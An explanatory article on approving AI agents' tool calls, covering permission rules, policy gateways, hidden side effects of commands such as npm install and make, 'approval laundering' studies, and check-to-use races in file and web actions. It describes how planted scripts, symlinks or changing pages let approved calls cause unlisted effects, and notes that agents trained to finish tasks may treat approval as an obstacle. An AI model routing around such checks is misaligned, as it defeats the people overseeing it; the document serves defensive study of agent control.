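# Approving an AI agent's tool call and controlling its real-world effects

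## How a tool call is approved, and what counts as its effect

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, acting on files, accounts and other software. The model only produces text, so to act, it outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named function or command with given arguments. Because a wrong call can delete data or spend money, most agent software requires a person or an automatic rule to approve the call before it runs. The approval covers the request, while the effect is the change that the call causes outside the agent. The same request can have quite different effects depending on what the tool sets off, what has changed since the approval, and what the agent did earlier.

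### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer lists the available tools and the arguments each one takes. The model reads that list with the user's task and outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a call, the application extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before producing its next output. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that point.

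In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The model inspects the disk, then outputs a call to a tool named `delete_files` with one argument, the folder `/srv/app/old-logs`. The application holds the call until it is approved, either by a rule that permits deletions in that folder or by an employee who reads the request and clicks yes. The tool then deletes the files and returns "412 files deleted", and the model tells the user that the old logs are gone.

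The model has only that line to go on. As Anthropic explains, the model receives the tool's description and its result, never the code behind it, so the model's closing message can be no more accurate than that result unless it makes another call to check. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response, so a check inside the application comes too late to stop it.

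### What each check has to go on

The simplest check compares a tool call with a list of rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three such lists. Deny rules block a call, ask rules require the user's approval, and allow rules let it run without asking. According to Anthropic's permission guide, Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. A rule may cover a whole tool, or only calls whose arguments fit a pattern, such as edits inside one folder. For shell commands, the pattern applies to the text of the command. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule like this covers the way the model usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program", which can be started in other ways.

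Argument rules can still encode a fair amount of knowledge about what commands do. The search program `find` normally runs without a prompt, but a general allow rule for `find` does not approve a `find` command that deletes the files it finds. Claude Code also prompts for approval before running a command that switches to another folder and then runs the version-control program git, because git can execute scripts stored in that folder. This method only covers side effects that someone at Anthropic foresaw and wrote into the rules.

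A policy gateway is a separate program between the agent and the tool. It checks each call against a written policy and can take into account facts such as whom the agent acts for and how much it may spend. Some products use a second model for a similar purpose. Anthropic offers a classifier that reviews shell commands and network requests before they run, and OpenAI has a reviewer agent for Codex that assesses the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI says it keeps the reviewer separate because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. A reviewer model can use context that no pattern expresses, but its judgement may vary.

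The person approving a call can know something that the call doesn't show, for instance that the finance team still needs last March's logs. But the prompt has to remind them of it, and a typical Claude Code prompt shows a short description, the command and a few options. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a bare "Allow this action?" solves little. It recommends showing the target, the arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. It also recommends fewer prompts, because people who see too many start to approve them mechanically.

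The position of a check limits its information too. Surapani and colleagues describe six positions.

| Where the check sits | Information available to it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that reach the tool by another path |
| In the program that runs the loop | The task, its steps and any helper agents | Anything outside that one framework |
| Around the tool | Tool name and arguments | Hidden side effects |
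| At a gateway or tool server | Target, operation and credentials | The user's task, and untrusted text that may have prompted the call |
| At the operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Whether the action serves the user's purpose |
| In the service that owns the data | Resource and operation | Who stands behind the credential |

Checks near the model have the most information about the task but the least power to stop an action, and the reverse is true near the resource, so the survey recommends checks at several layers. The operating-system row describes a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox setting, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval setting, which determines when it must stop and ask.

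### Effects and the commit point

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a durable effect as a change to state that matters outside the agent, such as an updated account, a sent message or a piece of deployed software. The commit point is the last moment at which the system can still withhold that effect. For the logs, this is when the file system removes a file. If the tool deletes the files one by one, there are 412 commit points, and they all come after the approval.

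*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) traces how software turns a user's words into a goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and a tool call into a concrete operation. That operation may differ materially from what the user asked for. An approval usually applies to only one step in this process, the tool call.

It helps to ask separately whether the deletion request was allowed, whether it ran, and whether it had only the intended effect. The rule or the employee's click settles the first question. A log of tool calls settles the second, if it stores the exact call. Neither record answers the third, so somebody has to look at the files and know which ones the user meant. A record can name the command correctly and still omit some of its effects. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the exact identity of a command and the coverage of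 its effects as distinct security properties.

The answer to the last question also depends on how precisely the effect is described. An approval record that lists the effect as "deletes files" covers every deletion, including the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore define coverage relative to a chosen vocabulary of effects. Santos-Grueiro calls for more detail, identifying an effect by its own identifier, its target, the operation and a digital fingerprint of the content. Even this description omits the user's purpose, which in this case was to remove logs that nobody needed any more.

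### How the same request comes to do something else

In each of the following versions of the story the check passes, and the tool runs exactly the call that the employee approved.

A path such as `/srv/app/old-logs` is a name, and the file system looks up what it refers to each time a program uses it. Suppose an administrator reorganises the disk just after the approval and replaces `old-logs` with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location, and the link leads to the folder of current invoices. The tool follows the link and deletes the invoices. This is a check-to-use race, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, points out that a name can lie inside a permitted folder while the object it refers to lies outside. Claude Code guards against this in its own file tools by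 checking both the requested path and the real location against its rules. When a tool opens an approved file, it also confirms that the path still leads to the same place.

A loss can also occur without the link. Suppose the folder has not changed since the approval, but it sits on shared storage, and a second team's server uses the same files under another name. When the agent deletes them, that team loses its only copy of its audit records. Repeating the check a millisecond before the deletion would give the same result, because the request included no information about the other server. This loss is an uncovered effect, meaning one that took place but is not listed in the approval record.

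An agent's earlier calls can also make an approved call harmful. An hour earlier, while tidying the application's folder, the agent moved some configuration backups into `old-logs` because they looked unused. The rules allowed the move, which destroyed nothing, and they also allow the deletion, but together the two calls destroy the backups, which nobody approved. The backups were already in the folder when the check ran, and the deletion affects nothing outside it, so neither a race nor shared storage explains the loss. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A rule might allow either step alone, and only a check that takes account of earlier calls could reject the pair.

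In each of these examples, ordinary administration or tidying is enough to cause the result, even without an attacker or a faulty model. Someone who controls the link, the storage or the files could also cause it deliberately.

### Every route to the effect

Security engineers faced the general problem long before language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on shared computers with possibly hostile users, and concluded that security added to a finished system would fail. The Air Force's work in those years produced the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource, resists tampering, and is small enough for people to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protection. One of them,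 complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, since a check protects only if every route to the effect passes through it. The teaching page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls complete mediation the core of access control today.

An agent can often reach the same files by more than one route. In Claude Code, a rule that keeps the file tools out of a folder does not constrain a script that the agent starts and that opens the files itself; Anthropic points users to the sandbox for that. Calls can also bypass a check within the approval system. Developers who build on Claude Code can supply their own function for deciding calls, but a call that an allow rule has already approved never reaches it. For checks that must cover those calls too, Anthropic recommends a hook, a piece of the developer's code that runs earlier in the sequence. Surapani and colleagues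 apply complete mediation at the moment of the tool call, which is a sensible place to start and guarantees that every call is checked. However, the link to the invoices and the second team's server are reached only after the call has passed that check.

### The case for deciding before the call

The early check still matters. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) argues that agents need fixed, automatic authorization before every call, and that neither model training nor later review can replace it. Training changes how often a model requests something harmful but doesn't guarantee any single output, and review finds harm only after it has happened. Uchibeke founded the company behind the system the paper proposes and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds regardless of that interest.

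The proposal gives each agent a signed "passport" that lists its capabilities and limits. Before a tool runs, a hook passes the call to a function

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

which takes the tool call T, the passport P and the policy Π and returns a decision D and a signed log entry L. The function denies the call if the passport is inactive, if the capability is missing from it, or if no policy exists for that capability. It then compares the arguments with each rule and denies the call at the first breach. The rules may contain only comparisons and tests of membership in a list, so the evaluation always ends and the same inputs always give the same decision. Suppose an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction tries to charge $500. A sandbox that permits connections to the payment service lets the charge through, and a screening model may find nothing odd about a well-formed request.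 The policy stops it before any money moves.

A persuasive message to the model doesn't change that calculation. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state as a theorem that if the checker is deterministic, contains no language model and stands in front of every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the policy denies. They call this a guarantee about authorization, not about how the model will behave. It also depends on every action going through the checker, an old condition known as complete mediation. Uchibeke likewise has to assume that the agent framework calls the hook each time.

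Uchibeke acknowledges that the system does not defend against permitted actions with unintended side effects. It also evaluates each call separately, so a series of small transfers could add up to a forbidden sum; a draft of the next version adds running totals to catch that. To keep decisions predictable, the design bars rules from consulting any external state. For the log request, such a rule can guarantee that `delete_files` never runs with any argument except `/srv/app/old-logs`, but it cannot check what that folder contains, who else uses it, or where the path points by the time the deletion starts.

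## How one approved command sets off effects the request does not name

Many of the commands that coding agents run set off further actions that are defined in other project files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with `make`, a program for building software. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The command `make clean` runs instructions from the Makefile, a file that the project's developers write. In one workspace, those instructions delete the folder `build/`, which the second half of the command creates again. In the other, they delete `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. Only the Makefile differs between the two workspaces, so someone who reads only the command can't tell which result to expect.

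### Where the extra effects come from

Software installation is a common case. A package manager downloads the libraries a project depends on and may also run scripts from the project or those libraries. The *scripts* documentation page for npm, the standard JavaScript package manager, lists seven kinds of script that `npm install` can run, from `preinstall` to `postprepare`. Some scripts run because of their name alone. For example, `npm run compress` also runs `precompress` and `postcompress` if the project has them. If a package contains a file named `binding.gyp` and has no install or preinstall script of its own, npm compiles code during installation. Someone can therefore change what `npm install` does by adding a file, without changing the command.

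A command's effects also depend on the folder it runs in. Without a package name, `npm install` installs whatever the current project lists, so the same command can fetch different libraries and run different scripts in different folders. A script can also check which folder the user started npm in and change its behavior accordingly. When npm runs a script, it adds the folder of programs supplied by the project's libraries to PATH, the list of folders the shell searches for programs. A program that the script names without a full path may therefore be one that a library supplied.

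Git lets a repository define hooks, scripts that run automatically at events such as a commit. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) reports 20 trials in a repository set up for the purpose. In 9 of them, a hook caused an approved commit to include a change that the request had not named.

A command meant only to display information can also start another program. Git's `status` and `log` commands normally just read a repository, but the repository's own settings can sometimes make them run a program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, therefore lists conditions for treating such a command as read-only. The command must not redirect git to another folder or configuration, share a line with a change of directory, or first create git's own storage files. The folder and its parents must also not contain certain repository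 files that could supply the settings. More broadly, Joshi would let a command run without approval only if the checker interprets it exactly as the shell will. Joshi's own agent software, Crewroom, does not yet meet that rule.

Configuration can also bypass a precaution the user has taken. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a weakness in npm. A library fetched directly from a git repository could include a settings file that changed which git program npm ran, even when the user had switched install scripts off.

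Package managers have since closed some of these routes. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer fetches libraries from git repositories unless the user allows it. It also blocks install scripts from dependencies by default, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. The rival package manager pnpm made the same change in January 2025, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. When a user allows a dependency's script, npm by default ties that approval to the version the user reviewed. Requiring a separate approval for the script is an improvement, but the stored approval still consists of a package name and a version number and doesn't list what the script does.

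Agent software often doesn't try to list a command's effects either. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the description of one shell tool, which gives the tool's side effects as "anything the command does". The software around that tool does not track which files a command changes, and the description advises the model to run `git status` afterwards. That would reveal changed files inside the repository but not a network request.

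### Two calls with incomplete records

Zhang and colleagues compare what an approval record lists with what the approved call then does. They call it "approval laundering" when a record identifies the call correctly but omits some of its effects. The term applies whether the omission comes from ordinary developer tools or from an attacker who controls a library or a settings file.

One of their cases is an installation in Vite, a popular tool for building websites. The researchers fixed the project at one saved version and used version 10.34.3 of the package manager pnpm. A coding agent requested approval to run `pnpm install` in the project's folder, with an option that restricts pnpm to the library versions already set for the project. The approval record contained this exact command and listed one kind of effect, starting a process.

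After the approval, pnpm ran the project's `postinstall` script, which started simple-git-hooks, a program that sets up git hooks. A comparison of the workspace before and after also showed a new file, `node_modules/.modules.yaml`. The run had both process and file effects, but the record listed only the process. Someone familiar with package installation could have inferred the missing file effect, because installations normally write files. However, the researchers' general rule for installations also predicted network use, which did not occur in this run.

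The new file is pnpm's own list of what it has installed, and it would have appeared without the `postinstall` script. So the Vite case shows that the record was incomplete, but not that a script did anything surprising. Stronger evidence comes from a similar run in webpack, another web-building tool, where the new files included small scripts created by Husky, a program that manages git hooks. The approved installation had set up other code to run at a later git command.

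The new npm default would not have stopped the `postinstall` script in the Vite case, because that script belongs to the project and not to a dependency. Vite's own *package.json*, the file that describes the project, lists it. The version of pnpm in the test already blocked dependencies' scripts unless the project's settings allowed them.

The other case involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Two coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, each made an approved call to a documentation lookup tool. The record listed the use of an MCP tool, but the evidence from the run also contained replies from a remote server, so the calls had used the network.

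General knowledge of the command doesn't help here, because an MCP tool may be a program on the user's own machine or a service elsewhere, and its name need not indicate which. A 123-byte project file named `.mcp.json`, available before the call, specifies how the agent connects to the tool. A checker that reads this file can add "network" to the record.

### What it takes for a record to cover a call

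The two cases lead to a definition. Write *a* for the approved call, *m* for the project files and settings that can add further steps, and *s*₀ for the state of the system at the start. Let C(*a*, *m*, *s*₀) be the set of all runs that could follow from these with the given tools. For one such run *τ*, Eff(*τ*) is the set of effects that occur. For an approval record *p*, Rep(*p*) is the set of effects that it lists. The record covers the call if

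Eff(*τ*) ⊆ Rep(*p*) for every run *τ* in C(*a*, *m*, *s*₀)

The record must include every effect of every possible run. A run begins when the approved call starts. It ends when the work finishes, goes idle or reaches another request that needs its own approval. The record must include effects even if the command later fails, along with the effects of any other programs the command starts.

The condition allows a record to list effects that never occur, so a Vite record with "process, file, network" would cover the run described above. But a record that lists every possible effect would cover every call and be useless to the person approving the call. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the listed effects occur when they test forecasts of effects.

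Because the record must cover every run, coverage is much easier to disprove than to prove. A single run with an unlisted effect shows that the record fails, while a run without one shows only that the record covered that run. Suppose an install script writes an extra file on Windows but not on Linux. A hundred clean tests on Linux would not reveal the extra file, and if the approval did not specify the operating system, the record would still be incomplete.

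As the vocabulary of effects for judging coverage, Zhang and colleagues use six labels:

- process, for starting a program;
- file, for changing files;
- environment, for changing the settings of a session or of the system;
- network, for communicating with another computer;
- container, for using a container, an isolated package of software;
- MCP, for using an MCP tool or capability.

These labels omit where data goes, how serious a change is, why the agent made it and which credentials it used. Both versions of `make clean && make` would get the labels "process" and "file", even though one deletes the source code. Likewise, a tool that sends a harmless search term and one that sends private code would both get the labels "MCP" and "network".

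Zhang and colleagues leave destination and severity to a separate policy. More detailed labels could include them, but a record that must name each file is harder to complete before the run than one that needs only the label "file". The six labels are a reasonable minimum for finding omissions, since a record without "network" can't contain the right destination, but a command can still be unsafe when its record includes every label that applies.

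### Why identical records defeat any policy

Zhang and colleagues prove that when two runs have identical approval records but need opposite decisions, a policy that decides from the record alone cannot guarantee the right decision on both.

Consider running `npm install` in two projects. In the first, the command only starts a process. In the second, an attacker has added a `postinstall` script, so the command also writes a file. This is a simplification, since real installations nearly always write files. Suppose the correct decisions are to allow the first installation and send the second back for another approval. Yet the record contains the same command and the single label "process" in both cases.

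1. The policy receives the same input for both installations, so it has the same chance of allowing each. Call this chance *x*. A policy with no randomness has an *x* of either 0 or 1.
2. It is right about the plain installation only when it allows it, which happens with probability *x*.
3. It is right about the installation with the script only when it withholds permission, which happens with probability 1 − *x*.
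4. These two probabilities add up to 1. To be certain of both decisions, the policy would need each of them to equal 1, for a total of 2, which is impossible.

A policy that always allows the command is right about the plain installation and wrong about the other, while one that always asks again gets the opposite result. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between allowing and asking is right half the time on each. In all three cases, the chances of being right on the two installations add up to 1. If the policy has further options, such as refusing outright, the sum can be lower than 1 but never higher. The same reasoning applies to any two runs with identical inputs and different correct decisions.

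The proof does not depend on how clever the policy is. The same limit applies to a stronger language model that reads the same text and to a person who decides from the prompt alone. Uchibeke's passport system must treat the two `make` commands alike because its rules cannot use outside state. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for grouping an agent's actions into transactions, states the same limit for whole histories of actions.

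The result concerns guarantees, though, and doesn't show how often a policy will be wrong. If one installation in a thousand contained a harmful script, a policy that allowed every installation would be right 99.9% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the one harmful script can do.

The system can get around this limit in two ways. The policy can use more information, for example by reading the project's `package.json`, so that its inputs for the two installations differ. Or the system can treat both installations as if they contained the script, by refusing them, asking again or restricting what they can reach. Asking again helps only if the next decision-maker learns something new, because a person who receives only the same command and label cannot tell the two installations apart either.

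Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks that come close to this situation. In each, a harmless-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless version of the tool. They then tested several automatic approvers, which read the request, the command or the conversation but did not see what the tool did.

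One of these, a model called TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 8.8% of the safe twins. It was therefore right on 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 91.2% of the safe twins, which add up to 100%, the maximum the proof allows. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing in either group. Claude Code's automatic approval mode blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of its dangerous tasks ended in harm.

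Greater strictness did not solve the problem. When the researchers' own approver saw only the command, it allowed harm in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. When it could read the whole conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. The conversation sometimes includes files the agent has opened, so the inputs were not always identical and the proof doesn't apply to every pair. Still, most of the caution fell on harmless commands. The same approver separated the two groups far better once it received a report of what the command had done in a trial run, which suggests it had lacked information, not judgement.

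These tasks contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless tools, a mix very different from that in ordinary work. The experiment measures how well an approver can distinguish them, but not how often a developer would encounter a harmful one.

### How often the records were incomplete

To measure the gap more widely, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that pairs approval records with runs. They saved the record and the relevant project files before each run, and identified the effects only from evidence gathered afterwards, such as transcripts and changed files. Digital fingerprints link the evidence to the run. They logged 149 attempts, of which 139 succeeded. When an agent completed the same task more than once, they kept only the latest success, which left 111 pairs.

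The tasks cover nine ways a command can lead to further steps: npm scripts, git hooks, Python build scripts, Rust build scripts, container builds, tasks defined in a code editor, scripts that start other scripts, tests that run code when they load, and MCP servers.

For each pair, the researchers checked whether the record would have covered the run, using three levels of information. The first level used only the fields in the record. The second added general knowledge of the command, such as the fact that package installations write files. The third added project metadata, which a program extracted from files such as `package.json` and `.mcp.json`. The researchers did not change the original records, so the figures for the second and third levels estimate what a better record could have contained.

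| Origin of the runs | Pairs | Uncovered effects with record fields only | With command knowledge added | With project metadata added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test projects built for the study | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Control tasks repeated in several products | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

Each number counts pairs with at least one uncovered effect. Keeping the first successful attempt at each task instead of the latest gives almost the same totals, 39, 16 and 12.

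General knowledge of the command resolved 23 of the 40 gaps, including all of those for Python and Rust builds, container builds and git hooks. It resolved none of the six gaps for MCP servers, though metadata then resolved two of them. This makes sense because a container build always does roughly the same kinds of thing, whereas a tool name can stand for almost any operation.

The 36% figure (40 out of 111) depends on the mixture of tasks, so it is not an estimate for everyday use. The total includes 40 control runs, which tested whether the way a product captures its requests could create gaps by itself. These runs produced no gaps, partly because the researchers sensibly did not count a program that only read an inherited environment variable, since reading changes nothing, or test output that only looked like MCP traffic. Leaving the control runs out of the total would raise the share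 from 36% to 56%.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish an incomplete record from a failed approval. All 111 pairs contain enough evidence to compare a record with a run. The researchers count a gap as a failure of an actual approval only if there is further evidence that the approval for that exact call was complete and that the run used the saved files.

#### Runs on public projects

The 11 runs on public projects are fewer but closer to real work. The researchers scanned nine repositories, found 81 places where a command could lead to further steps, and chose eight cases before recording any runs. The cases include webpack, Vite, the Python installer pip and Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Ten of the 11 runs had an effect that the record omitted. In the other run, the agent loaded an MCP configuration that activated nothing, which doesn't count as an effect under the study's rules.

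Eight of those ten gaps came from installations and builds. The record listed a process but omitted the files the run changed or, in two cases, the container image it created. Command knowledge resolved all eight. An experienced developer would expect a build to write files, so these omissions matter mostly when an automatic rule treats the list of effects as complete. The other two gaps came from the calls to the documentation tool and were resolved only when the metadata program read `.mcp.json`.

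The file was missing from the Vite record in two coding agents, and the network use was missing from the MCP record in two. These four runs involved three products: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code. Neither gap appeared in all three, but a fault in a single product cannot explain either one. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings privately to the products' makers, Anthropic, GitHub and Alibaba.

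#### The gaps that metadata did not resolve

All 13 gaps that remained after the last step came from test projects that the researchers built to isolate particular mechanisms. These gaps show that reading project files can miss an effect, but not how often this happens in ordinary software.

The absence of misses in the eleven runs on public projects is just as limited as evidence. If the metadata program missed an effect in one run out of five, eleven independent runs would still produce no misses about one time in twelve. These runs were not independent, since several came from the same case. The researchers also applied the program to these runs after the runs had finished. They tested forecasts made before the run on a separate group of projects.

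A complete list of effects can also leave out information the user needs. For the documentation tool, `.mcp.json` shows before the call that the tool will use the network. But the code that handles the request runs on a remote server and isn't in the project.

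## How the world can change between the check and the action

An approval record can list every effect of a tool call correctly when someone reads it and still be wrong by the time the call runs, because files move, prices change and other people keep working. A forecast of the call's effects goes out of date for the same reasons, and the owner of a resource may withdraw approval before the action. Programmers first studied these check-to-use races in ordinary software, and much of what they learned also applies to agents.

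### The classical file race

The standard account is *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996), which concerns Unix programs that run with more privileges than their users. Such a program could write to almost any file, so before saving a user's data, it checks with the operating system that the user may write to the file with a given name. If so, the program opens the file by name and writes to it. But as in the example of the link to the invoices, the name may come to refer to another file between the check and the opening, and the program may then write to a file that the user has no right to change.

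Such a race is exploitable when the program leaves an interval between the check and the action, and an untrusted person can invalidate the check's result during that interval. For a file path, whether someone can do this depends on every folder in the path. Protecting `/srv/app/old-logs` achieves little if someone can replace the `app` folder above it. Bishop and Dilger count users as trusted only if they will not change the path during the interval, so an administrator who is reorganising the disk doesn't qualify, even if they mean no harm.

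Unix partly solves this problem with the file descriptor, a number that the system gives a program when it opens a file. The descriptor keeps referring to that file even if another program renames it or gives its old name to something else. A program that does all its work through the descriptor therefore can't switch to a different file partway through.

Using a file descriptor doesn't solve the permission check, because a user's right to a file also depends on the folders along its path, and the descriptor gives no information about those. Another solution is to make the check and the action one atomic step. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, suggest an option for the "open" operation that would apply the user's own permissions as it opens the file.

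A sequence of separate Unix calls provably cannot replace a single call that both checks permission and returns a fixed reference to the file. Each call is atomic, but the sequence is not. Suppose a program can check permission only by name, no such combined call exists, and the file under that name can change between any two calls. Then a permitted file might be in place during every check and a forbidden one during all the remaining calls. The program would get consistent answers throughout, so adding more checks would not reveal the problem.

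A failure that is rare in tests may become common once someone tries to cause it. Even after careful tuning, Dean and Hu exploited the race in only 14 of one million attempts on one machine. They proposed checking and opening the file several times, so that a failure would require several unlikely events in a row. A year later, in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated that method with very high probability, along with a stronger randomized version.

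Even when a tool holds a stable reference to a folder, the folder's contents can change. If the deletion tool held a reference to `old-logs` from the moment of approval, a later link to the invoices could not redirect it. But the tool would still delete any file that a colleague saved in that folder between approval and deletion.

A check can go stale without an attacker or an AI agent. In October 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, could not open new connections to its DynamoDB database service in one region for almost three hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several programs kept the service's network addresses up to date, each working from a plan. Before starting, each program checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One program ran unusually slowly, and another applied a newer plan before it finished. The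 slow program then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because it had made its check at the start of the job and not within the transaction for each update. A clean-up process deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service.

### Why agents leave more time for a change

Many agents that operate a desktop take a screenshot, send it to a model and then click at the location the model returns. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed the gap between the screenshot and the click on ten tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Dean and Hu had to tune their tests to hit the shorter gap between two Unix calls, but in six seconds a page can finish loading or a colleague can save a file without anyone timing it. Waiting for a person's approval can add far more time, since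 an employee may not answer the prompt until after lunch.

The model cannot notice the change on its own. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) points out that each tool result is a snapshot of a file, a database record or the status of a piece of work. The snapshot may be out of date as soon as someone changes the original, but it stays in the conversation, and the model continues to rely on it until it receives a newer one.

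In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's actions are stale, meaning that they suited the screenshot but no longer suit the screen when the agent carries them out. On 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, 17.4% of steps were stale with a large model and 17.2% with a smaller one. These rates are high for a benchmark on which little changes by itself. However, Su and colleagues inferred staleness from changes on the screen, and many of the stale steps must have done little damage, because the agents still completed 66.3% and 56.3% of the tasks, respectively.

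One response is to give the model newer information. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* proposes software that tracks where each tool result came from and updates that result in the conversation when its source changes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes a training method in which the model receives new observations while it is still reasoning. In the road-crossing game Frogger, the model can then change its plan in time to avoid a collision. Both methods reduce the time the model spends working from old information, but the world can still change after the model chooses an action.

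### The first study of tool-using agents

Research on this race in agents is recent and sparse. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on it. The earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), studies agents that make several tool calls in a row, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model.

Lilienthal and Hong took 66 tasks that each need at least two tool calls from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office. They labelled a task as exposed if one call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. By this standard, 56 of the tasks were exposed when the agent followed the benchmark's reference sequence of calls. Nobody changed anything between the calls, so the figure measures how often a race was possible, not how often one did harm. A high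 number is expected because most useful tasks involve reading something and then acting on it.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies. In one, a model rewords the user's request before the agent plans its calls. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. The agent's own plans were exposed in 55 tasks with the original wording and in 53 with the new wording. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools. A more basic obstacle is that the agent still has to read first and act afterwards unless some tool can do both in a single step.

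They also tried to detect risky sequences automatically. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked pairs in which the first tool reads something that the second might change. A monitor then watched for those pairs while the agent worked. It caught 25% of the exposed cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own sequences. The tool descriptions alone don't show how the calls in a particular task depend on each other. In one published run, the monitor flagged an agent that read a page on one website and posted to another, although the post could not have changed that page.

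The third remedy, tool fusing, shortens the time between the two calls. When the agent proposes the second call of a marked pair, the software replaces it with a combined tool that performs both operations without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

Other programs can still make changes during the remaining 0.07 seconds, although Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused operation as atomic. The fused operation may also fail to reread the information that the action depends on. In another published run, the user wanted to reply in the Slack channel where Alice had asked about a coffee mug. The fused tool listed the channels again and sent the reply, but it did not reread the messages that had determined the choice of channel. If Alice had deleted her question in the meantime, the tool would still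 have sent the reply.

With all three remedies in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the earlier counts, in which 55 of 66 plans (83%) were exposed. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference, but they may have counted only the runs that their monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, and eight out of 66 tasks is 12%. If so, the improvement was about three tasks, and both percentages omit most of the exposed runs.

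### When a web page changes before the click

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, look at a single step, from the moment an agent reads a web page to the moment it acts on it. Pages routinely change after they first appear, as advertisements load, banners open and prices refresh. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page when the agent reads it and *s*₂ its state when the action takes place. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the element or value to which the action *a* refers in state *s*. A race occurs if

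*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

Between the check and the action, the page can change so that the same action has a different target. For example, if an agent clicks a fixed point on the screen after a late-loading advertisement has pushed another button there, it clicks the wrong button. If the advertisement appears at the bottom of the page and the original button stays where it was, the page has changed but the click is still correct.

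The researchers built a benchmark called DYNWEB around three kinds of change. Nine of its 14 cases use pages made for the study, and five use real websites, including Amazon's home page and a shared Google spreadsheet. The researchers ran ten open-source agents on every case.

| What changes | Ordinary example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A rotating banner moves on to the next offer | 5 | 7 of 10 |
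| Data | A ticket price rises above the user's limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Time limits | A one-time password expires | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The agents Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use resisted every layout change. They find elements through the page's code instead of clicking at screen coordinates. If an element has moved, the click still reaches it, and if it has disappeared, the action normally fails. Another agent, Midscene, also reads the page's code but clicks at screen coordinates, and it failed when the layout changed.

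An element reference works much like a file descriptor and has the same weakness. It leads to the right purchase button even if the price beside the button has gone up by $200. This counts as a change of target only if the definition treats the price as part of what the action refers to.

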